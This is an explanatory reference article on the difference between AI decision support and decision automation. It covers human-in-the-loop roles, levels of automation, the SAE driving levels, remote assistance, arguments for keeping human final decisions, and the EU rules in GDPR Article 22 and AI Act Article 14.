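# Decision support and decision automation in AI systems: who makes the final decision, and which safeguards carry over

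## What it means for a system to advise and for a system to decide

Decision support and decision automation are two ways of using a computer system's output. In decision support, the system informs or recommends, and nothing takes effect until a person decides, as when software marks suspicious patches on a mammogram for a radiologist to judge. In decision automation, the output takes effect unless someone intervenes, as when software brakes a car before the driver has seen the obstacle. Hospitals, banks, public offices, airlines and armed forces use both, and many products combine them.

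The quickest way to tell whether a system advises or decides is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A system that reads scans for a radiologist advises, because no diagnosis is issued until the radiologist acts, whereas automatic braking decides, because the car brakes even if the driver does nothing. The system's sophistication makes no difference. A thermostat automates a decision, though a very small one, while a model that reads ten thousand scans a day is still only advising as long as a person has to act on its recommendations.

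Engineers drew much the same line before the current wave of AI. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a decision aid as an automated system that helps people decide, whether or not they ask for help, for instance by narrowing the options or suggesting one. The standard adds that an aid should give users data for a judgement, not commands they must carry out. This matters because a person who must carry out a system's commands takes part in the process but doesn't make the decision.

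### Gates and switches

Writers on AI usually discuss this using the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which are now used very loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" now covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a third term, "human in command", and illustrate it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. Their example of a human in the loop is a researcher who reviews the system's choice of trial participants, and it is hard to see how the two roles differ.

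Baum and Laux propose classifying people by their causal role in a decision instead of their position in the process. A person is in the loop, or a "gate", if the process can never produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process produces decisions whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override the result. Someone who can only watch a screen is neither.

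On this account, a person whose sign-off is required is a gate, even if they sign routinely. A person who watches outputs and can stop them is a switch, because each output goes out unless they intervene. Baum and Laux think this watching still matters, since the watcher would have stopped a defective output. When a switch does intervene, the person is necessary for that particular result, so the two roles can look alike from outside. The roles differ when the person lets an output through, because only a gate has to approve it first.

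In Baum and Laux's scheme, a person can oversee a system before, during or after its decision process. Before the process, the person sets limits on what the system may do and revises them in light of how it behaves. (Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revise as mere design.) During the process, the person monitors in real time and can intervene before the output takes effect. Afterwards, the person reviews the logs every day or every week and corrects what the system will do next, perhaps by adjusting its parameters or having it retrained. Only a person who acts during the process can change the current decision, but review afterwards may become the most common of the three. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the scheme to a real case of periodic review and predicts more such work, because delayed checking scales better as systems grow more autonomous.

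One of Baum and Laux's own cases fits their classification awkwardly. When an office releases decisions only after someone has reviewed the whole batch, they class the reviewer as a switch that acts during the process, with a delay. But if the batch cannot leave without the review, the reviewer is a gate by their rule about sign-off, whereas a reviewer whose batch leaves on schedule regardless is a switch. One can determine which applies with the do-nothing test, but only by knowing what the office does when nobody reviews a batch.

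A driver can have a different role for each function of the same car. If the car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it picks routes around traffic by itself but lets the driver overrule it, the driver is a switch for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver is neither at that moment. But if the driver can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand, the driver is a switch that acts in advance. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is meant.

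A credit model computes a score without anyone's help, and a loan officer then grants or refuses the loan. Causal analysis cannot settle whether the scoring or the lending is "the decision", as Baum and Laux concede.

### The ten levels

An older tradition grades automation by degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale, and later schemes such as SAE International's levels of driving automation belong to the same family. In plain words, the ten levels run as follows:

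1. The system offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own programming determines whether the person hears of it.
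10. It acts with no human involvement.

Under the do-nothing test, a person's silence changes nothing up to level 5 but lets the action through from level 6 on. Baum and Laux put the break in the same place, treating an approval requirement as a gate and a veto window as a switch, although the step between them is just one more increment on the scale. The two may look nearly identical on the screen, with the same proposal above the same two buttons. But a busy, tired or absent person holds everything up at level 5 and in effect agrees to the action at level 6.

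For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers not to go beyond level 4, where the system suggests a preferred alternative. This limit is one level lower than the causal test requires, because at level 5 the system still cannot act without a person's approval.

The "types" in the 2000 model are four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and executing it. A system can rank high on the scale at one stage and low at another. For example, a bank might automate much of the work on an application by having a system collect the applicant's records and calculate a score, but leave the decision entirely to an officer. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, so automating even the first two stages alters the officer's job.

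In a 2020 paper available from STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that a single scale like the ten levels implies that more automation must always mean less human control, with full automation as the goal. He also quoted Sheridan, co-inventor of the scale, who in 2000 was surprised at how seriously people had taken it. The objection applies to reading the levels as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect the break between levels 5 and 6. A more important gap here is that levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards, but none specifies whether anyone has the job of watching.

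### Three arrangements and one loan

In supervised decision automation, someone has the task of watching the system and correcting it as it acts. At SAE Level 2, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In unsupervised automation, nobody has the task of watching each action as it happens. Decision support is a third arrangement. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, similarly distinguishes applications that need a user's confirmation, applications that make decisions a user can correct or override, and applications that run almost entirely without people.

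People misclassify supervised automation more often than any other arrangement, because a person is visibly present. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists as a myth the belief that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it.

In a hypothetical loan application, the applicant is solvent, but the bank's files include a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, so the model outputs "decline".

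Suppose first that the system only advises. The score and a recommendation to refuse arrive in a loan officer's queue, and no letter goes out until she decides. If she is ill for a week, the application waits, which may be as bad as a refusal for an applicant whose house purchase closes on Friday. The requirement that she act protects the applicant, because she may read the file first. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, she might sign the refusal even though the address attached to the missed payment is in another city.

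If the bank switches to supervised automation, the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer, who watches the day's decisions come in, stops it. If she is ill and nobody covers for her, it still goes out. The FAA standard distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice that the automation has gone wrong. The officer made an error of commission when she signed the bad refusal, but under supervised automation her likely mistake is an error of omission, failing to spot the refusal before five. According to the standard, early training may reduce errors of commission among newcomers but is less likely to reduce errors of omission. If so, the bank can't count on the training it gave officers for signing decisions to work as well for monitoring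 them.

Under unsupervised automation, the refusal letter goes out within seconds and nobody has the job of reviewing it. People still oversee the system before and after it decides. A credit committee chose the cut-off score last spring and can change it, and an auditor samples refusals every month. But neither is likely to see this particular file, so the applicant will probably have to seek a correction, and must first find out that one is needed. Because nobody checks each decision for errors, the bank needs grounds for trusting the system before it runs. One way to set out these grounds is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

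### Approving and overseeing

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a process and to intervene where this would substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. The overseer stands outside the process and need not handle most cases, whereas an approver is part of it. Someone who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them is therefore not an overseer. European data-protection guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish regulator AEPD, go further and treat a decision as solely automated if the person involved routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result.

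The causal test therefore establishes a person's position in the decision process, but not whether they are effective in it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of their own conduct (they are not exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. A person who acts as a switch in the process is guaranteed only the means to intervene.

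In four workshops, Faas and colleagues also watched psychologists and computer scientists check the marks that an AI model had given to student answers. Participants had twenty minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or about fifteen seconds an answer. They often went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. This was a small exercise with printed sheets, and we can't infer from it how professional examiners would behave after a year in the role. But the results suggest that people who are experts at a task will start doing it again when asked to oversee it.

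One person can be both a gate and an overseer. In Baum and Laux's car example, the driver is a gate because he must enter the destination, and he also oversees the driving. They allow this but expect conflicts, since a person who helps to run a process loses some of the detachment needed to criticise it. They propose adding a second, independent overseer higher up who looks at patterns across cases, and interfaces that show the operator where his judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They admit that neither measure removes the tension.

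AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on a user's behalf, often make the user an overseer as well. Developers design them to ask for approval as they work, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says blurs the line between the two roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a level at which the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs a permission. The paper lists as an open problem how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. One level up, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

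### Who settles, who can stop, who answers

Disputes about whether "a human decides" tend to mix up three questions: who has final decision authority (the power to settle what takes effect), who can stop the system, and who answers for the outcome. In the loan example, the officer settles the case when the system advises, and the system's output settles it when nobody is watching. A risk manager may be able to shut the model down in both arrangements without settling any individual case. The bank owes the applicant an explanation in both arrangements.

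Institutions can benefit when people confuse who makes the final decision with what shapes it. According to *When is a decision automated*, an analysis of automated systems and fundamental rights, governments under criticism tend to reply that the tool does not make the final decision, as happened with an algorithm the UK used on visa applications. That may well be true, but the complaint was usually about what shaped the outcome and who should answer for it, not who made the final decision.

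People can accept all of these distinctions and still disagree about who should make the final decision. Some hold that a person must decide when the stakes are high, with the system only advising. Others accept that a system may do the whole task, and want lawmakers to write separate safety rules for it instead of stretching rules that assume a human decides. A third group cares more about influence than formal sign-off, and would regulate advice that people nearly always follow as if it were a decision. A fourth objects mainly to keeping people on standby, and wants either a person who is fully engaged in the task or a system that can manage without a person stepping in.

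## How SAE Levels 3 to 5 move the driving task from person to system

Driving consists of many small decisions, and they don't all pass from the driver to the machine at the same point. People usually describe who does what using six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), published by SAE International, a worldwide association of engineers.

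SAE first issued J3016 in 2014, largely adopting a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a level for full automation. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly produced the current edition in April 2021. It sharpened the line between Levels 3 and 4 and introduced terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to a project entry from the German standards body (DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*). The British standards catalogue still lists ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, as current and under review. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus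 Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) is a newer scheme for heavy vehicles, separate from J3016.

### What the driving task includes

The part of driving that SAE divides between person and system is the dynamic driving task. It has six subtasks:

1. steering
2. speeding up and slowing down
3. monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
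4. carrying out the response
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures

Everything on this list happens in real time, in traffic. The list excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE follows a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon, which separates the strategic work of planning a trip from tactical work, such as deciding when to overtake, and from the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. A passenger in a Level 5 car makes none of the tactical or split-second decisions but still decides when to leave for the airport.

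In a robotaxi fleet, software may also pick the times, routes and even destinations of trips. SAE still regards these as the user's choices, because the software works to purposes that a dispatcher has set. But if a car follows a route that software picked and nobody had to approve, the route is an automated decision under the do-nothing test, regardless of the dispatcher's purpose. The SAE levels don't reflect this because they cover only what happens on the road.

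A system also has to perform its part of the driving task continuously to count as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking automates a decision, but a car with only this feature is at Level 0 because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0 because it doesn't respond to other vehicles.

### Who does what from Level 2 to Level 5

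The levels also depend on the operational design domain (ODD) and the fallback. The ODD is the conditions in which a manufacturer has designed a feature to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from doing its part of the driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the ODD. A person may perform the fallback by taking over and driving on. Otherwise the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

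At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed. It can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to keep monitoring, complete the response to events and correct the system where necessary. The driver also performs the fallback. A Level 2 feature has an operational design domain (ODD), but the manufacturer need not design the feature to stay within it, and the driver must judge when to switch the feature on.

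At Level 3, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). The system must also detect the limits of its ODD and must not operate outside them. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must be able to drive. This user must respond to a request to intervene, which is the system's alert to take over. SAE calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring. For example, a person who hears a telephone ring was receptive to the sound but was not necessarily monitoring the telephone.

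The Level 3 user must also respond to obvious vehicle failures, even without an alert. In one of SAE's examples, a front tyre bursts, the car pulls hard to the left, and the user feels it and steers onto the shoulder. In another, the glass falls out of a side mirror, but the user isn't expected to notice because the failure isn't apparent and doesn't affect how the system drives.

At Level 4, the system also performs the fallback, so nobody has to stand by, and anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway feature may alert the passenger shortly before the motorway ends so that they can continue the trip by driving manually. If the passenger is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, so SAE doesn't class the alert as a request to intervene.

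Level 5 removes the ODD limits. The system can drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional car. It may still have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or a flood, as a human driver would. A car that its manufacturer confines to the United States for legal or business reasons can still be Level 5 if the technology could work elsewhere.

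| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Where the feature works | Role of the person in the driver's seat | What happens if that person asks to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Within its ODD | Driver, who supervises | System disengages immediately |
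| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Within its ODD | Fallback-ready user | System disengages immediately |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Within its ODD | Passenger | System may delay, or the design may not allow it |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive | Passenger | System may delay, or the design may not allow it |

From Level 3 up, the system also takes over signalling, which makes some equipment unnecessary. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles that only an automated driving system (ADS) drives.

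A level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might have a Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car after everyone has got out. On one trip, its owner could be a driver, a fallback-ready user and, once out of the car, a dispatcher who sends it to park. The owner would need to know at each moment which role applied.

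### A radar failure at each level

Suppose a car is travelling in the middle lane of a motorway when its forward radar fails. SAE International works through this failure for Level 3 and gives similar cases for other levels, so we can infer what should happen at each level.

At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the traffic. If a fault occurs, the system may detect it, display a message and switch itself off at the same moment, as in SAE's example of a Level 1 steering feature with a broken camera. The driver then has to take over all of the driving immediately. If the system doesn't detect the fault, the first sign could be that the car isn't slowing down for the lorry in front. The driver has to notice this and brake. The definition of Level 2 includes no further protection if the driver fails to act, though some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop when the driver shows no sign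 of supervising.

At Level 3, the system detects the failure and issues a request to intervene. It keeps driving at a lower speed for at least several seconds to give the user time to take over in an orderly way. The user then becomes the driver and decides whether to continue manually or stop. If the user doesn't respond, the system disengages after "an appropriate time". SAE doesn't specify how long that is, and how long people need is one of the main disputes about Level 3. Once the system disengages, the vehicle may have a failure mitigation strategy, such as a controlled stop in its current lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE treats this as a function of the vehicle, separate from the ADS, and J3016 doesn't require manufacturers to provide it.

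At Level 4, the system detects the failure and responds to it. It might slow down, leave the active lanes, stop on the shoulder, turn on the hazard lamps and call for assistance. It has to keep control until the car reaches a minimal risk condition, so it doesn't give a person a set time to take over. It may ask a passenger in the driver's seat to drive, but it can't depend on the passenger accepting. Only a rare catastrophic failure, such as the loss of the main power supply and then of the backup, would prevent the system from performing the fallback. A failure mitigation strategy may then stop the car wherever it is.

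A Level 5 system responds to a broken radar in the same way as a Level 4 system, but the two differ in how they handle bad weather. Suppose the radar is fine but heavy rain begins, and the Level 4 feature has an ODD that excludes heavy rain. The Level 4 system has to end the trip or let a willing passenger drive, whereas a Level 5 system continues for as long as a typical driver could.

Other road users might not be able to tell why an automated car has stopped. A car standing in the middle lane with its hazard lamps on may be there because a Level 4 system judged that stopping in the lane was the least risky option, which SAE counts as a minimal risk condition, or because a Level 3 user never took over, which SAE counts as failure mitigation. The difference is whether a working ADS brought the car there after weighing the situation, and it matters a good deal for what the manufacturer has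 to prove about the system.

### Why a feature that can stop by itself may still be Level 3

Some Level 3 features can perform the fallback on their own in favourable circumstances. For example, a feature might pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder next to the car, but need a person when there is none. SAE classifies such a feature as Level 3, not "almost Level 4", because it relies on a person at least some of the time.

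The SAE levels tell people what they have to do, so a feature that can cope with nine failures out of ten is still Level 3. Its user can't know in advance whether the next failure will happen beside an empty shoulder or in a tunnel, and so has to be ready to take over all the time. Unlike a passenger at Level 4, that user can't sleep on the motorway. Improving the feature to cope with 99 failures out of 100 makes the trip safer but doesn't change the user's job. It may even make the job harder to do well, if people find it difficult to stay ready for something that hardly ever happens.

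The same rule applies when the person on standby is outside the vehicle. A driverless shuttle that occasionally relies on someone at a remote desk to perform the fallback is at Level 3.

### Why a Level 4 system may refuse a takeover

A Level 3 system must give up the driving as soon as the user asks. SAE derives this requirement from the user's duty to respond to failures that the system doesn't monitor, such as a broken suspension part. The user could not do so if the system kept control of the vehicle.

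That reason disappears at Level 4, where safety doesn't depend on the person taking over. Taking over at the wrong moment can be dangerous, so the system may delay the handover. In one of SAE's examples, a car in a tight curve may hand over gradually as the passenger's steering shows that he is fully engaged again. In another, a convoy of cars is travelling fast with gaps that may be too small for people to drive safely, so the system may leave the convoy before letting the passenger drive. A manufacturer may also rule out takeovers altogether to reduce the risk of crashes, and some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Their passengers may have an emergency lever to request a stop, but the system still determines how to carry it out.

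The driving task and the power to overrule the system therefore move at different levels. The system takes over the task at Level 3, but the user can still take the car back at once. At Level 4, the system can override what the person in the car wants, at least while a takeover would be dangerous. In Baum and Laux's terms, a Level 3 user is a switch for every manoeuvre, while a Level 4 passenger may be a slow switch or no switch at all. Anyone who wants a person in the car to have final decision authority therefore has more reason to object to Level 4 than to Level 3. But the Level 3 user's authority is limited in practice, because someone who hasn't been watching the road has little to base a decision on.

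### "Driver support" that acts by itself

J3016 classes the features at Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support" and those at Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving". *SAE Update* (2021), SAE International's newsletter for members, reports that the 2021 edition introduced the name "driver support". SAE means that these features support a driver without replacing one, since the driver has to perform the rest of the driving task.

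A Level 2 system steers and brakes unless the driver intervenes, so it is supervised automation rather than advice. The driver's main risk, like the loan officer's under supervised automation, is an error of omission.

SAE leaves features that only advise, such as a blind-spot warning, out of its classification because they don't move the vehicle. The boundary between advice and action therefore lies below Level 1.

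An exception at Level 2 shows how much depends on the design of the controls. In one of SAE's examples, a driver gets out near a parking space and makes the car park itself by holding down a button on the key. If a dog runs into the way, the driver lets go and the car stops. The car needs the driver's continuous input throughout the manoeuvre, so it also stops if the driver faints. If a driver faints while using a Level 2 feature on a motorway, the system keeps driving without supervision, at least until some other device detects the problem. SAE assigns both features the same level because they divide the driving task between person and system in the same way.

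### Designed roles and legal duties

J3016 defines roles by the manufacturer's design, even if people don't fulfil them. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, although he can't respond. A Level 4 system also remains at Level 4 when the manufacturer tests it on public roads with an employee supervising, because the supervision isn't part of the production design.

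Nobody can establish a feature's level by watching a car drive. SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively verify the level, and that the manufacturer assigns it based on what it knows about the design. The level makes clear what the user is supposed to do, but it provides no evidence that the system or the user does their part well. A manufacturer could truthfully label a feature Level 3 on the assumption that users will respond within a few seconds, and the label would remain correct even if most of them didn't.

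SAE takes actual behaviour into account only in noting that monitoring the user is primarily useful at Levels 2 and 3, to counter misuse, including overreliance. These are the two levels at which the system depends on a person who may have little to do.

The document also imposes no requirements. SAE calls the levels descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal, and warns that words such as "driver" may have a different meaning in law. It avoids the word "control" when describing who does what, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" could wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the vehicle.

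J3016 moves the driving task to the system but has no rule on who pays when the system performs it badly. A legislature or a court has to decide that. Many readers still find legal consequences in the levels. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), an industry analysis, states that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 up and lists this among the reasons carmakers are retreating from Level 3. Lawmakers can use the levels to assign liability or for other purposes. China, for example, has issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect in July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The first global technical regulation on automated driving won approval in June 2026, as China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported. Regulators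 create the duties in such rules, even where they borrow SAE's vocabulary.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The human helpers of a driverless car usually do one of two jobs, remote driving or remote assistance. In remote driving, a person outside the driver's seat brakes, steers or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. SAE doesn't count this as driving automation, since a human is doing the driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the system information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and the system goes on performing the whole dynamic driving task.

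In one of SAE's examples of remote assistance, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks, and the vehicle follows it by itself.

These cases reverse the usual arrangement of decision support, because the person advises and the machine acts. But the assistant also controls whether the vehicle stopped in front of the bag can move, because it waits for the assistant's instruction. If the assistant is busy with another vehicle, the car stays where it is. This is annoying for the passengers and perhaps for the traffic behind, but much safer than a remote driver's connection failing in the middle of a turn. The greater danger is that the assistant is wrong about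 the bag. The system still watches for obstacles as it drives, but it has just been instructed to disregard the one that made it stop.

So people can remain important to a service at Level 4, even though the table above lists "system" in every driving column. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under an SAE affiliate, published voluntary guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). The guidance also covers recurrent training, interface design and the assistants' well-being. J3016 defines the assistant's role but, in keeping with its purpose, doesn't specify how well the assistant must perform it.

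### The objection to numbered levels

*Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), an article in SAE International's own magazine, described the classification as "perpetually controversial". The main criticism is that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 leads people to think that a higher level means a better or more advanced product and that Level 5 is the goal. Shneiderman made the same objection to the ten-level scale, and the SAE levels are at least as open to it.

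SAE International says the levels are categories, not ranks, and do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or the order in which products should appear. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses closed off by barriers, while a Level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE admits that, for simplicity, it merged the question of who does what with the question of under which conditions, so it asks people to give a feature's operational design domain (ODD) along with its level. Without the ODD, "Level 4" could mean a shuttle between two terminals or a taxi that covers most of a city.

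This reply is right about the definitions, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Readers understandably see a ranking, because the committee chose consecutive numbers, named the top four levels "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", and wrote of "higher levels of driving automation" in its own notes. Plain names for the person's role, such as "supervising driver", "driver on standby" and "passenger", would tell users most of what they need to know without presenting the levels as steps towards a goal.

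The industry has also added informal levels to SAE's scale. SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels because they blur the division of roles, yet S&P Global uses "Level 2+" and "L2++" for systems that allow hands-free driving on motorways and can start a lane change themselves. The plus sign means that the system may be far more capable than an ordinary Level 2 feature, but the driver's role is still that of Level 2, which is to supervise constantly. A buyer who takes "2+" to mean "nearly 3" might reasonably conclude that the system needs less supervision, which would be dangerous.

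## The view that a person must make the final decision

The SAE levels describe who does the driving but don't specify who should. Many people think a person should continue to make decisions about prison sentences, visas and loans however good the software becomes, and several governments have written some version of that view into their rules.

Supporters of this view are mainly concerned with decisions that matter a great deal to a particular person and can usually wait while someone thinks about them. They rarely want a person to approve every output. Nobody asks an official to approve each message that a spam filter blocks, and an emergency brake has to act before anyone could approve it.

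### Why a person should decide

The most practical argument is that a person can consider facts missing from the data. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant missed both because her son was in hospital. The office's software records the missed appointments but not the reason. A caseworker who talks to the claimant can take the reason into account, even though nobody thought of such a case when designing the form. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives similar examples of welfare cases that a system should hand to a person, such as hardship that the claimant can't document.

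This argument, however, depends on whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes than the model. An agency could connect its software to hospital records, and caseworkers overlook things too. If the model were more accurate, even in unusual cases, the argument would favour the model. The other arguments for a human decision depend less on accuracy.

When an official refuses an application, she has to give a reason if the applicant asks, and she may change her mind if the applicant disputes it. Software can also produce an explanation, such as a list of the factors that lowered a credit score, but the list only describes how the model arrived at the score. Someone at the bank still has to claim that those factors justify refusing the loan, and defend that claim if the applicant objects.

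A person can also show mercy, which means treating someone more gently than a correct application of the rule would. A judge may think that a defendant deserves the usual sentence and still reduce it because the defendant is dying. A programmer could add an exception for terminal illness, but that exception would become part of the rule and wouldn't help a defendant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. But the same freedom can also let a judge go easy on people who remind him of himself.

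Another argument for this view is accountability. An official who decides badly can lose her job or have to explain herself in court. A company can pay damages for what its software does, but supporters of human decisions think it matters that someone has put her name to each decision, knowing that she might have to answer for it.

Some supporters go further and hold that institutions owe people a judgment by another person, even if a machine would judge more accurately. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, whether or not they could do them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued on democratic grounds that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so a judge should be someone who could in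 principle be the defendant, which a machine never could be. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, made a related argument about weapons in a 2013 report: a person should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He doubts that human decisions are reliably more transparent or fairer than automated ones, and suggests that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His argument is hard to dismiss, because someone wrongly refused asylum may take little comfort in knowing that a human made the decision. People who think human judgment has value of its own should be able to say roughly how many additional errors they would accept to keep it, but they seldom do.

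All of these arguments also assume that the person considers each case. An officer who signs three hundred refusals in a morning is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but she isn't exercising judgment or mercy. Any rule that requires a person therefore has to specify what that person must be able to do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article doesn't cover a film recommendation, because its effects aren't significant enough. It also doesn't cover a mortgage refusal if an officer read the file and made her own decision.

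An organisation may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. By default, therefore, a human must make the final decision, but under the contract and consent exceptions a human reviews it only if the affected person asks.

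The restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can avoid it by adding a loan officer. But under the European guidelines that AEPD quotes, the decision still counts as solely automated if the officer routinely applies the system's output. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right where a lender draws strongly on it.

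In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Its package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would have replaced the right with a statement that fully automated decisions are allowed under specific conditions. The Commission said this would increase legal certainty. In its summary, *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, the law firm Steptoe predicted a significant change in the EU's approach to automated decisions. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition that had only limited exceptions.

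The Commission also wanted to widen the contract exception. At present, a bank that relies on it may face the objection that automation wasn't necessary, because a loan officer could have made the decision. The amendment would remove this objection. The bank would still have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective systems, but it would not have to compare them with a loan officer.

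National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text from May, again describes Article 22 as a right in its explanatory recital, but keeps the point that a bank may automate a decision that a person could have made. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament have to wait until Parliament has its own position, which is due in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

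### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many of the same decisions, because its "high-risk" category includes systems that score credit applicants, select job candidates or assess benefit claims. Article 14 doesn't require a person to make each decision. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

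- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system must then assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The item about automation bias is an odd requirement to place on a designer, who can't make anyone heed an on-screen warning.

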